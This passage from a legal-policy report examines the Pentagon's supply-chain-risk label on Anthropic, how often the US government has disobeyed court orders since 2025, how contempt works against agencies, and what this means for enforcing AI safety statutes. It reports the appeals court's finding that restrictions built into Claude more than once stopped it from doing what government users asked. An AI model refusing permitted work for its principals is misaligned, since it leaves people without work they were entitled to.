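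Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

### How a second statute kept the label in place

Despite Lin's ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was legally right, though the post sounded defiant. Lin had no power to review the Section 4713 designation, her order did not cover it, and the D.C. Circuit had declined to pause it.

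The surviving label mattered a good deal to contractors. According to A&O Shearman, the standard clause implementing Section 4713 requires them to look for Anthropic products in their work on a covered contract, report any they find within three business days, and submit a plan for dealing with them within ten. The firm thought an aggressive reading could even cover a contractor that used Claude to write software that later ended up in a military system. The government had agreed that the Section 3252 label did not cover that use.

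Lin's ruling therefore changed rather little within the Pentagon's supply chain, but it freed civilian agencies from Trump's ban and let companies that sold to the military keep Anthropic as a supplier or customer for unrelated business. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

On obedience alone, the record favours the government. It appealed Lin's March injunction but did not seek an emergency stay. When it later asked her to delay the permanent injunction, she refused, noting that the government had been complying for more than five months. We cannot tell from the case what the administration would have done without Section 4713, which made compliance easier by preserving most of what the order took away.

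### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) finds a reasonable security judgment in many of the same events. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. That left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

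Lin had examined both points and gave them much less weight. The government's repeated example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation came from one executive's question to a contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon, before Trump and Hegseth acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to that use. But the two judges in Washington were willing to defer to the Pentagon's doubts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

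The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to respond.

The judges' legal disagreement was over the word "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, says the majority gave the word a neutral meaning, roughly to arrange or control something skilfully. On that reading, a supplier's motive is irrelevant, and Anthropic's control over what Claude will do counts as manipulation because it can prevent some military uses.

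Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented only on this point. She interpreted the word in light of the law's history and the nearby terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who work by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Henderson warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would certainly count as a risk, no matter how openly it acts.

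The two courts' readings of "supply chain risk" are compatible, since "an adversary" is plainly narrower than "any person", but the courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a buyer insisting on its terms. This may be partly because Lin was also judging the two social media posts, which were full of abuse about ideology and extended the punishment far beyond military contracts. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion, which looks much more like a purchasing decision.

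There is a serious argument for the government's position. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, agreed with Lin that national security cannot end judicial review. But he argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations. Elected officials, not Anthropic's executives, answer for how a war is fought. This argument justifies buying from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it is harder to use it to justify a label that also makes other companies drop Anthropic.

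### What has happened since

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they make rehearing more likely than usual.

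Contractors have less reason to wait for the courts. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A label can do much of its damage by driving away cautious customers while the courts are still deciding whether it is lawful.

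An AI safety statute could have narrowed the Pentagon's demand, which was for all *lawful* uses. Anthropic's two limits were only company policy. If Congress had prohibited a use, or required developers to keep a particular safeguard in models they sell to the government, the demand would not have covered that use or the removal of that safeguard. Anthropic could have pointed to the law instead of its own judgment.

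Protection against retaliation is harder to draft. The FRONTIER Act's limit on emergency restrictions would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon gave a different reason and used purchasing powers. A clause that named only Section 3252 would also have failed, because Section 4713 was available. Congress would need to forbid any federal purchasing decision that penalises a developer for keeping a safeguard the statute requires, whichever law the agency cites. It would also need to let the developer challenge all such decisions in a single court.

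## How often the US government has disobeyed court orders since 2025

The government complied with Judge Lin's order in the Anthropic case, but that was one of many cases. By May 2026, opponents had filed more than 700 lawsuits over the Trump administration's policies, and immigrants had filed tens of thousands of petitions against their detention. Journalists, judges and researchers have tried to count how often officials disobeyed after losing. Their results range from about 1 percent to 35 percent, mainly because they counted different things.

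### Accusations and findings

The best-known early figure comes from a Washington Post review of 337 lawsuits, published in July 2025. Judges had issued substantive rulings against the administration in 165 of them, according to Scottish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases*. In 57 of those 165, or 35 percent, officials were accused of defying the ruling or frustrating the court's oversight. That category is broad, and the complaints in The Independent's *What order?* include slow responses and misrepresented facts. Baude and colleagues accept that some of the accusations depend on interpretation but are convinced that the accusations are "directionally correct".

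In May 2026, the Associated Press used a stricter test, counting only lawsuits in which a district judge had ruled that the government was violating an order (Thanawala, 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*). It found at least 31 in the administration's first 15 months, on subjects that included mass layoffs, spending cuts and deportations. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which a court had at least temporarily blocked the administration, which implies a total of roughly 250. Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents 7.

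The Post's 35 percent and the AP's 12 percent are compatible if roughly one accusation in three leads a judge to find a violation. At the AP's rate, judges would have found violations in about 21 of the Post's 165 lawsuits, a little over a third of the 57 that drew accusations. That proportion seems plausible, since a slow reply or a misleading filing may frustrate a judge without violating an order. The calculation is rough because the AP covered a longer period and more cases.

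It also doesn't show what happened to the other two-thirds of the accusations. Some were presumably wrong, and in others the judge may not have ruled yet, as in one dispute that Thanawala describes. In December 2025 Judge Kymberly Evanson permanently blocked the Education Department from discontinuing grants that paid for school psychologists and social workers. California and 15 other states then accused the department of evading her order with new rules, including an initial six-month limit on funding. The department replied that it wanted to see progress before releasing more money and that the order did not forbid the limit. Evanson had not ruled on the accusation by May 2026, but several school districts had already sent layoff notices or cut posts. The Post's method would count this case, but the AP's would not.

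A judge may also prefer to get an order carried out without formally finding a violation. In four more lawsuits, the AP found that judges criticised the government's response but made no clear written finding. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) used a standard between the other two, counting cases in which judges had voiced concern about noncompliance. Its total rose from 16 in September 2025 to 26 that November. The cases range from what a judge called a "flagrant violation" to those in which the judge only expressed concern.

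We do not have a matching count for earlier presidents. The scholars and former judges Thanawala interviewed could recall at most a few violations in the full four-year term of any other recent administration, including Trump's first. Their memories may be incomplete, and no recent president has faced so many lawsuits, but neither point easily explains the gap between "a few" and 31.

### Immigration detention

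Most of the documented violations are in immigration detention cases. People detained by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can challenge their detention with a habeas petition, and the number of petitions rose sharply after the administration began holding many immigrants without a chance of bond. Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo (2026), in *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants*, counted 100,793 between January 2025 and December 1, 2026. According to Astudillo (2026), in *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained*, most judges rule against the administration in these cases, so the government has had a very large number of orders to obey.

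In late January 2026, Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and a George W. Bush appointee, summoned ICE's acting director to explain in person why the agency had not obeyed his order to give a detained man a bond hearing or release him. The administration had sent 3,000 immigration agents to the state that winter. ICE released the man within hours, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing, but he attached to his order a list of 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases since January 1. He warned that busy judges had compiled the list in a hurry and that it certainly contained mistakes and omissions, according to the text in Just Security's *Confrontation in Court*. A month later, Reason (2026) reports, he cut the 74 cases to 66 and added 77 new ones, bringing the total to 210 violated orders in 143 cases.

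Michael Farbiarz, a New Jersey judge, made the government count its violations of court orders in immigration detention cases. A senior Justice Department official reviewed 547 cases in the state since December 2025 and reported 52 violations, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In 17 of them, ICE had moved a detainee after a judge prohibited the transfer. Officials also missed 12 deadlines for bond hearings and deported one person to Peru despite an injunction, according to Mediaite's *DOJ Admits to Violating Court Orders in Immigration Cases Over 50 Times*. The official called the violations unintentional, though ICE had still not brought back several of the people it had moved. Another New Jersey judge later called the list incomplete.

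The widest count comes from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. For *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, Pompilio and Wittes (2026) started with press reports and the judges' lists, then used Anthropic's Claude to write programs that searched federal court dockets for similar cases. People read each result and included a case only if a judge had found that the government had not fully followed a specific order. Each case counted once, even if officials had broken several orders in it. The count excludes cases in which the government had only annoyed a judge, for example by repeating arguments that had failed dozens of times.

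The 300 cases vary a lot in seriousness. The most common violation, in 143 cases, was failing to file a document on time, and some documents were an hour late. In 110 cases, officials did not release someone by the deadline. In one of those, the government told the court it had freed a man when it had not. In another case, a Minnesota judge barred ICE at 11:32 a.m. from taking a detainee out of the state. ICE received the order but still moved him to Texas that afternoon. The government deported eight people despite orders forbidding it.

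Pompilio (2026) reports in *1,444 Cases* that the total had reached 1,444 cases by December 7, 2026. Some of that rise must come from better searching, since she found 56 more cases within four days of publishing the first list.

| Count | What it counts | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, to July 2025 | Lawsuits with accusations of defiance | 57 of 165 | 35% |
| Thanawala, to April 2026 | Lawsuits in which a judge found a violation | 31 of about 250 | 12% |
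| Schiltz, early 2026 | Violated orders in Minnesota detention cases | 210 orders in 143 cases | No total available |
| New Jersey review, from December 2025 | Violations the government admitted | 52 in 547 cases | About 10% |
| Pompilio, to December 2026 | Detention cases in which a judge found a violation | 1,444 of 100,793 filed | 1.4% |

The 1.4 percent figure is too low as an estimate of how often the government disobeys court orders in detention cases. Many petitions never led to an order that the government could violate, and if only half of the petitions did, the share would double to almost 3 percent. Docket searches also miss violations. Some of the violations on the New Jersey list did not appear in their case files and became public only because the government had to look for them. New Jersey's 10 percent comes from a more thorough search, but it covers only one overloaded district.

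It is unclear whether officials meant to disobey in most of these cases. Schiltz, who had threatened ICE with criminal contempt, told the New York Times in September 2026 that "most, if not all, of the noncompliance was due to incompetence", though he still thought it serious. He said the government's lawyers in Minnesota had "struggled mightily" without adequate resources. Pompilio and Wittes agree that the caseload caused many errors, but they find the government's explanations harder to believe when the same violation recurs across the country. They also found that judges eventually got the government to comply in almost all cases, usually by issuing further orders or threatening contempt.

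An AI safety statute would probably produce a few important orders a year, so the thousands of hurried detention cases are a poor guide to whether the government would obey them. The AP's figure of one in eight is a better comparison, because those lawsuits mostly concern policies that the administration cared about. The government could still disobey through incompetence. For example, an Under Secretary of Commerce with a staff of four might miss a court's deadline for publishing an audit without intending to defy the judge.

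### Legalistic noncompliance

The administration has rarely said that it will not obey a court. In *Legalistic Noncompliance*, Deacon and Litman (2026) argue that it instead disobeys while using legal language to claim that it is complying. They call this legalistic noncompliance.

The best-known example is from March 2025, when the government was flying Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. At an emergency hearing, Judge James Boasberg told the government to return to the United States anyone on a plane that was about to take off or already in the air. At least two planes went on to land in El Salvador, where the government handed over the passengers. Its lawyers then argued that Boasberg had prohibited only "removing" people, and that anyone who had left American airspace had already been removed. They also argued that only his written order counted, and that it did not repeat the instruction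 to turn the planes around. Litman and Deacon reply in *How to Hide a Constitutional Crisis* that removal in immigration law means taking someone to another country that lets them in, and that the written order incorporated what Boasberg had said at the hearing.

The government's argument did better in the appeals court than Litman and Deacon's reply might suggest. Judge Katsas thought officials had not violated the order because it was ambiguous, while Judge Cornelia Pillard thought it was unambiguous and that they had violated it. Judge Rao later wrote the decision that ended Boasberg's contempt inquiry. According to a critical post on LexBlog, that decision rested on the order's supposed lack of clarity. Katsas and Rao are also the two judges who upheld the Pentagon's label on Anthropic.

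The government used a different technique in the dispute over foreign aid in early 2025. A judge ordered it to end its general freeze on the funds but still let officials cancel contracts individually through a proper process. Within weeks they had cancelled all but about 500 of the more than 6,000 contracts of the US Agency for International Development, and they said they had examined every one. Over three weeks of working days, that would be more than 350 decisions a day. Litman and Deacon describe a similar case at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where a judge had halted mass dismissals. The government sent dismissal notices to more than 1,000 employees and said it had assessed each of them individually.

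This technique would work well against an AI safety law. If a court barred the Commerce Department from having a policy of refusing licences to all AI verifiers, the department could accept the ruling and then reject each applicant separately, for reasons that sound specific. To prove a violation, the applicants would have to show that the reviews were a pretence, which could take months of argument over internal documents.

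Officials can also literally comply with an order and then immediately undo its effect. In Colorado, the American Civil Liberties Union documented at least 18 people whom ICE escorted out of a detention centre, as judges had ordered, and immediately arrested again. A judge summoned ICE's local director to a hearing on November 9, 2026, where the agency said it had ended the practice.

Deacon and Litman do not offer a test for telling legalistic noncompliance from an ordinary bad argument. A test is needed because the lawyers for any losing party read an order as narrowly as they reasonably can, and the case of the planes shows that appeals judges may disagree about which readings are reasonable. One useful sign is whether officials asked the judge to clarify the order before they acted on their own interpretation, since a government that wanted to comply would have a reason to ask.

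Deacon and Litman also worry about "legalized noncompliance", in which judges who fear open defiance adopt rules that let them describe the government as compliant when it has done little or nothing. Their example is the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had deported to El Salvador by mistake. The Supreme Court held that a judge could require officials to "facilitate" his release, but questioned whether she could order them to "effectuate" his return. The government relied on that distinction for weeks while it resisted bringing him back.

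### The government's defence

The White House denies that there is a pattern of defiance, and some legal scholars agree, including two cited by Baude and colleagues. Adrian Vermeule of Harvard wrote in July 2025 that lower-court judges, not Trump, were defying the Supreme Court. Ilan Wurman wrote that Trump's lawyers had "at times approached the line but never crossed it".

Both were writing before the worst of the detention cases. It is now hard to maintain that the government has never violated court orders, because the Justice Department has admitted to doing so 52 times in New Jersey, though not on purpose. The judges who have found violations are not all political opponents. In September 2026, a Trump appointee held the administration in contempt over a deportation (Lotz, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*).

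The government's record in the higher courts gives it a stronger argument. In 15 of the AP's 31 lawsuits, an appeals court or the Supreme Court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the district judge could do about the noncompliance, or both. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told Thanawala that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning", and that many of the judges who found violations had ignored laws that plainly prohibited their rulings. Reader Supported News' *How ICE Defies Judges’ Orders to Release Detainees, Step by Step* quotes a Justice Department statement that also blames "rogue judges", both for the flood of detention cases and for the concern over obeying orders.

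In December 2025 Judge Sunshine Sykes in California ruled against the policy of holding immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official said the ruling wasn't binding, and the administration went on denying bond hearings around the country. In a February decision, Sykes accused officials of acting as if the Constitution did not exist. An appeals court blocked that decision a month later, finding that she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring hearings nationwide. So the government was probably right about the limits of her authority, but it had acted on that view for months before any higher court agreed.

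Under *Walker v. City of Birmingham*, a party that disobeys a court order is not excused by later winning its case. The White House told Thanawala that it would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings", and the word "lawful" could let officials decide for themselves which rulings are lawful. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let the government resume deporting people to countries other than their own after a judge had found that it violated his order. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the Court "rewards noncompliance" each time it grants such relief.

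Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits, or roughly ten, and higher courts helped the government in 15. Even if those two groups do not overlap, about six lawsuits are left in which neither happened. Courts have blocked the administration in some 250 lawsuits, so outright, lasting defiance of a ruling that survives appeal still appears to be uncommon.

### Compliance with the Supreme Court

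The administration has treated the Supreme Court differently from the courts below it. In response to questions from five justices during the 2025 argument in *Trump v. CASA*, the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before the Court, promised that the government would respect the Court's judgments and opinions. Baude and colleagues call this perhaps the broadest formal concession the executive branch has ever made to the Court's authority.

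The largest test came on February 20, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs at the centre of Trump's economic policy. He called the justices "a disgrace to our nation", then signed Executive Order 14389, ending the tariffs he had imposed under nine earlier orders and telling officials to stop collecting them as soon as practicable. He also announced new tariffs under other statutes. Fleisher (2026), in *Is ICE Defying Court Orders?*, does not count the new tariffs as evasion, because the Court had decided only that one statute did not authorise tariffs. The government kept its label on Anthropic in much the same way.

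Fleisher gives other examples. The National Guard left Chicago after the Court ruled against its deployment, and Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, was still voting on interest rates in February 2026. The government also brought Abrego Garcia back, but much less willingly. Senior officials insisted for weeks after the Court's decision that he would never return, and he was brought back in June 2025 to face criminal charges.

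Several things may explain the difference. The Supreme Court issues few rulings against a president, and compliance with a tariff ruling is as easy to check as it was with Truman's steel mills. A loss at the Supreme Court is also final, so the government gains little by stalling. A district judge's order can be appealed, and if officials delay, a higher court may block the order before they have to comply. Delaying in that hope is not unreasonable, since the government has won at least something on appeal in nearly half of the AP's cases.

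Orders under an AI safety law would start with district judges, and most would never reach the Supreme Court. The tariff case was unusually fast and still took about ten months from the first lawsuits to the Supreme Court's ruling. If a court ordered the Commerce Department to publish a safety audit and officials resisted for that long, the developer might already have replaced the model.

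## What judges can do to an agency that disobeys

When an agency ignores an injunction, a judge's strongest response is to hold the agency or its head in contempt. A private company in contempt may face a fine that grows every day until it complies. Federal agencies almost never pay such fines, partly because the law is unclear and partly because higher courts have avoided settling it.

### How contempt works

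Lawyers for the university laboratory that won an order to publish a safety audit, but received forty blacked-out pages, would ask the judge to hold the agency in contempt. The judge could then issue an order to show cause, which requires the agency to explain why it should not be penalized. If the judge decides that the publication order was clear and the agency broke it, the judge can find the agency in civil contempt and impose a sanction.

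Most civil sanctions pressure the agency to comply and end once it does. The judge can fine the agency for each day it withholds the audit, or jail the responsible official until the agency releases it. The judge can also order the agency to compensate the laboratory for its losses.

Pressure is useless if nobody can undo the breach, for example because the agency has destroyed the audit. Criminal contempt can still punish the disobedience with a fixed fine or jail term, but it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that someone wilfully broke a clear order. Baude and colleagues call it "fanciful" to expect the Justice Department to prosecute if the whole government has decided to defy the court. If the department declines, the judge may appoint a private lawyer as prosecutor. The Supreme Court accepted such appointments in 1987, but Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh criticised them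 in 2023.

Civil contempt doesn't require a prosecutor and can't be pardoned, but sovereign immunity may bar a fine against an agency. Under that rule, the government does not have to pay unless Congress has agreed. The Justice Department has repeatedly invoked it. Plaintiffs reply that Congress waived immunity for lawsuits that do not seek damages, and that courts must be able to enforce their judgments. No higher court has settled the question. The Constitution also forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation, though Parrillo thinks an agency could probably pay a contempt fine out of its existing budget (*The Endgame of Administrative Law*, 2018).

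Judges depend on the US Marshals Service to jail an official. The president can dismiss its leaders, but ordinary deputies have legal protection against being fired without cause. Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, found no case since the Civil War with any sign that a president might call the marshals off. He expects a president to try it only over something of extreme personal importance. A dispute about a model that the White House considers vital to competition with China might qualify, but one about a routine audit would not.

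### What Parrillo found

Parrillo and his research assistants searched court records for contempt proceedings against federal agencies and officials. In district court dockets since about 1990, they found more than 1,400 lawsuits, about one a week, in which someone had asked for a contempt finding or the judge had raised the possibility.

Judges granted very few of these requests. Parrillo found 82 suits with a contempt finding, 67 in a database of judicial opinions and 15 more in the dockets. The 82 are not a share of the 1,400, because the opinions go back much further. They include findings that a higher court later overturned and findings about misconduct during the lawsuit, such as failing to hand over documents.

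The sanctions hardly ever lasted:

| Sanction | Times judges tried it | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the agency | 13 | Three small fines that nobody appealed |
| Jail for an official | 4, including credible threats | A few hours at most |
| Fine on an official personally | 9 | Three fines on truly disobedient agencies' officials, of $2,000 to $6,500 in 2017 dollars |

Higher courts stopped the larger fines on agencies, sometimes with only hours to spare. They usually ruled on grounds specific to the case, and so avoided deciding whether a judge may fine an agency at all. Even a fine on an individual official would normally come out of public money, since governments nearly always reimburse officials for liabilities they incur at work.

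The official who came closest to going to jail was Charles Sawyer, Truman's Commerce Secretary. All three AI bills of 2026 depend on that office. In 1951 Sawyer was using hardball tactics to avoid obeying a judgment about the ownership of a shipping company, and the D.C. Circuit came within two days of jailing him. The Supreme Court then issued a series of stays, and the plaintiffs settled for much less than they had won. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting from one stay, accused his colleagues of signalling that they were unwilling to punish a lawbreaking government.

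Judges have practical reasons to hold back from punishing an agency. It is hard to identify the person responsible inside a large agency, and a fine takes away money that the agency may need to comply. Jailing the head of an agency would disrupt all its other work. In 2011, Judge Edward Korman, hearing a case against the FDA, admitted from the bench that he did not know exactly how to hold the agency in contempt or what he would do after that.

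Parrillo thinks judges have avoided admitting that sanctions are unavailable, both because the small chance of jail may still frighten officials and because judges may one day need to punish someone who openly defies them.

### Shame, and what has happened to it

Agencies nevertheless work hard to avoid contempt. Parrillo found many examples of an agency that had been delaying but quickly began to comply when a plaintiff asked for a contempt finding. According to a 1985 report on the Environmental Protection Agency, managers there took the threat seriously and personally, "even though the threat is not real".

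His explanation is shame. Officials work among people who expect the government to obey courts, and those people all learn from a contempt finding that the official did not. Most agencies also depend on Justice Department lawyers, who appear before the same judges year after year and have reputations to protect.

Parrillo saw two ways in which contempt findings could lose their power to shame. A finding is shameful only while people believe that disobedience is rare. It also shames only officials who care about the opinion of people who believe in obeying the courts, so in a polarised country, one party might see no disgrace in a finding against its own side.

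Both dangers have grown since 2025. Judges have found that officials broke orders in 1,444 immigration detention cases. Most of these findings are milder than contempt, so the number is not comparable with Parrillo's 82, but disobedience is clearly not rare. Trump has also called for the impeachment of James Boasberg, the judge who investigated the deportation flights to El Salvador, and the Justice Department filed a misconduct complaint against him. A contempt finding from Boasberg might even help an official whose career depends on the president.

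The norm has not disappeared, though. The government still denies disobeying, which it would have little reason to do if disobedience had no consequences. Judges have also found that senior officials dislike explaining themselves in person. Parrillo's 2019 essay *Negotiating the Federal Government's Compliance with Court Orders* calls orders for such testimony "quasi sanctions" because they force an agency's leaders to pay attention.

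Judge Patrick Schiltz summoned Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, to testify, but promised to cancel the hearing if ICE first released a detained man. ICE released him, so Lyons no longer had to testify and Schiltz never had to decide whether he could punish Lyons.

Just Security describes two similar episodes. In March 2025 Judge William Alsup in California ordered Charles Ezell, the acting head of the federal personnel office, to testify about his sworn statement that he had not directed agencies to carry out mass firings. The government withdrew the statement instead of letting him be questioned, and Alsup ruled against it. Gregory Bovino, a Border Patrol commander in Chicago, testified after a judge received reports that his agents had violated her limits on tear gas. He had claimed that he threw a canister after a rock hit him, but video showed that he threw it before. The judge found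 his testimony "not credible" and issued a broader injunction, but the government got it paused on appeal, and the plaintiffs later dropped the case.

The article, written by someone who works for an organisation that helped bring the Chicago case, accepts that the other two officials may have had different reasons for avoiding court. Lyons may have thought that freeing one man was easier than flying to Minneapolis. The threat also seems to have done little to stop the wider pattern of violations. Schiltz warned ICE that he might summon Lyons again if violations continued, yet his list of them kept growing, though some of the cases he added may have predated the warning. If he was right to blame most of the violations on incompetence, shaming the agency is a poor remedy because it doesn't fix a shortage of lawyers.

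### The deportation flights

The case over the El Salvador flights, *J.G.G. v. Trump*, shows how criminal contempt works when the government resists at every stage. By April 2025 the passengers were in a Salvadoran prison, and the Supreme Court had cancelled Judge Boasberg's order because the passengers had sued in the wrong district. Under *Walker v. City of Birmingham*, the government could still be punished for disobeying the order before it was cancelled, and Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt.

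Boasberg gave the government two options, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. It could cure the contempt, for instance by asserting custody over the passengers, or it could name the officials involved. He would then refer those officials for prosecution, and might appoint a prosecutor himself if the Justice Department declined.

In August 2025 a D.C. Circuit panel stopped Boasberg's inquiry by two votes to one, with the two judges in the majority giving different reasons. Judge Katsas relied on the ambiguity of Boasberg's order, while Judge Rao objected that Boasberg was using the threat of prosecution to make the government comply with an order that no longer existed. The full court declined to rehear the case in November. Some of its judges thought the panel had been wrong but saw no need to intervene because the panel's order had "no further practical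 effect" (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Boasberg then resumed his inquiry.

A second D.C. Circuit panel ended the investigation again on April 14, also by two to one, in *In re Donald J. Trump* (2026). The majority, as quoted by Law & Crime, held that Boasberg's order "said nothing about transferring custody" and that he had no reason to keep investigating because the government had already named the official responsible, Kristi Noem, then the Homeland Security Secretary. In June a majority of the court's eligible judges voted to rehear the case. A *Brief of 204 Former Judges*, filed by the Democracy Defenders Fund (2026), supported Boasberg. Its signatories, including the prominent conservative Michael Luttig, said a court cannot exist without the power to punish contempt.

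The full court heard three hours of argument on September 29 and gave no date for its decision. The Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation flights* (2026) reports that the judges often seemed deeply sceptical of the government. Brett Shumate of the Justice Department argued that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job, not a judge's. Judge Patricia Millett asked why Boasberg could not first find out whether other officials deserved scrutiny. According to Law360, Shumate answered that Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and move on.

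Shumate is right that judges do not investigate ordinary crimes. But under his approach, the department that defended the flights in court would decide whether to prosecute Noem, and it would know only what the government had chosen to disclose. Even if Boasberg wins, the president could pardon anyone convicted. Boasberg can probably achieve no more than a public record of who decided what, which he still did not have eighteen months after the planes landed.

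An AI statute could produce the same kind of case. Suppose a court forbids an agency from giving a dangerous model's weights to another government, and officials send them anyway. Nobody can recall copied weights, so a daily fine would achieve nothing, and the judge would have to pursue criminal contempt, as Boasberg did.

### Choosing an order in the first place

Because sanctions are so uncertain, a judge may have more influence when deciding what to order than when punishing disobedience. Baude and colleagues describe seven choices that judges face but decline to say which options are best.

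Judges must decide whether to predict how the government will react to an order. A judge who never considers this may write an order that is easy to evade, or one so demanding that officials refuse to carry it out. But judges may predict badly, and a judge who dislikes the president is likely to expect lawlessness. The Supreme Court may also be tempted to give the president some victories so that he will accept his defeats. That would give him a reason to take extreme positions that he can afterward give up as losses. He also chooses which cases to bring to the Court as emergencies, so he can pick his strongest.

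A judge can also issue a declaratory judgment instead of an injunction. This avoids a confrontation over control of the president's conduct, but wastes time if the government ignores the declaration.

A judge writing an injunction must decide how detailed to make it. Precise terms leave less room for excuses, but an evasive official can also see from them exactly what is not forbidden. A broad order is harder to get around but also harder to enforce by contempt. The appeals judges faulted Boasberg's order for failing to mention the transfer of custody, which a longer order might have covered. He had only hours to write it, and planes were already leaving.

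Baude and colleagues also consider whether a judge might deliberately choose something like the "legalized noncompliance" that worries Deacon and Litman, by wording an order so that the government can satisfy it while ignoring its purpose. This lets the court avoid a confrontation it might lose, but leaves the plaintiff without a remedy. Like Deacon and Litman, they give the Supreme Court's Abrego Garcia ruling as an example.

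Higher courts can back the district judges who deal with disobedience directly, or restrain them to keep the president on good terms with the judiciary as a whole. Baude and colleagues think rough treatment by higher courts has already demoralised federal judges, and they warn that judges who feel unsupported may apply the Supreme Court's rulings less faithfully. Judges must also decide whether to warn the public about disobedience. When J. Harvie Wilkinson, a respected conservative appeals judge, did so in the Abrego Garcia case, his warning carried unusual weight. But public warnings can make defiance look normal and encourage more of it. Parrillo saw this danger in publicising violations, and Schiltz took that risk when he published his list.

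In *Some Realism About Constitutional Remedies*, Schmidt and Metzger (2026) argue that the current administration does not habitually apply legal limits to itself. They compare it to Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who sees the law only as a prediction of what a court will force him to do. Their examples are cancelled grants and the dismissal of officials whom Congress had protected from removal. In both kinds of case, courts have had to decide whether the injured person can get an injunction or only money. They argue that if the government only has to pay, it can lose every case and still get everything it wanted.

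The argument applies well to AI. If an administration unlawfully cancelled the contract of a laboratory that tested models for the government, damages would compensate the laboratory, but nobody would test the models. An injunction restoring the contract would serve the public better. But if officials refused to comply, the judge would again have to rely on contempt. The judge would also have to assess the character of a particular administration, a kind of judgment that Baude and colleagues fear will depend on politics.

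### Ordering a regulator to inspect or halt a model

An injunction restoring a contract requires the government to act, and Parrillo found that agencies have the most trouble complying with such orders. An agency can usually obey an order to stop by doing nothing, but an order to act may require staff and money it does not have, interfere with its other legal duties, or force it to decide before the scientific work is finished.

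Officials therefore go back to the judge and ask for more time. The judge must decide whether the agency is really overstretched or is using its workload to hide incompetence or political reluctance. This is hard to judge, partly because the law makes it difficult to obtain an agency's internal documents, so many judges grant extension after extension. Judge Jack Weinstein took six years to get the health department to send clearer notices to Medicare patients who had been refused benefits. In a wildlife case, a court told the Interior Department to write a rule promptly and to report every 60 days. The department did nothing for nearly 13 months, and the court then set a schedule that gave it almost three more years.

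Frontier developers replace their models much faster than that. Suppose Congress requires the Commerce Department to inspect each frontier model before release, and a court finds that the department skipped one. The judge orders an inspection within thirty days. The department replies that its four qualified people are busy with another company's model and that a hurried inspection would be worthless. This may all be true, even if the staff is small because the White House wanted it small. The judge allows another three months, and by then the developer is selling a newer model. The department could also meet the deadline with a superficial inspection, and the judge would need technical help to see what was wrong with it.

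Compliance with an order to halt a model is easier to check, since the Commerce Secretary either signs a suspension or does not. But judges would probably be much more reluctant to issue such an order, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the model and the expert agency would have declined to act on the same evidence. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" suspend a model but does not have to, so there would be no duty for a court to enforce. Even if a statute imposed that duty, a Secretary who signed only because a court ordered it could ignore whether the developer obeyed.

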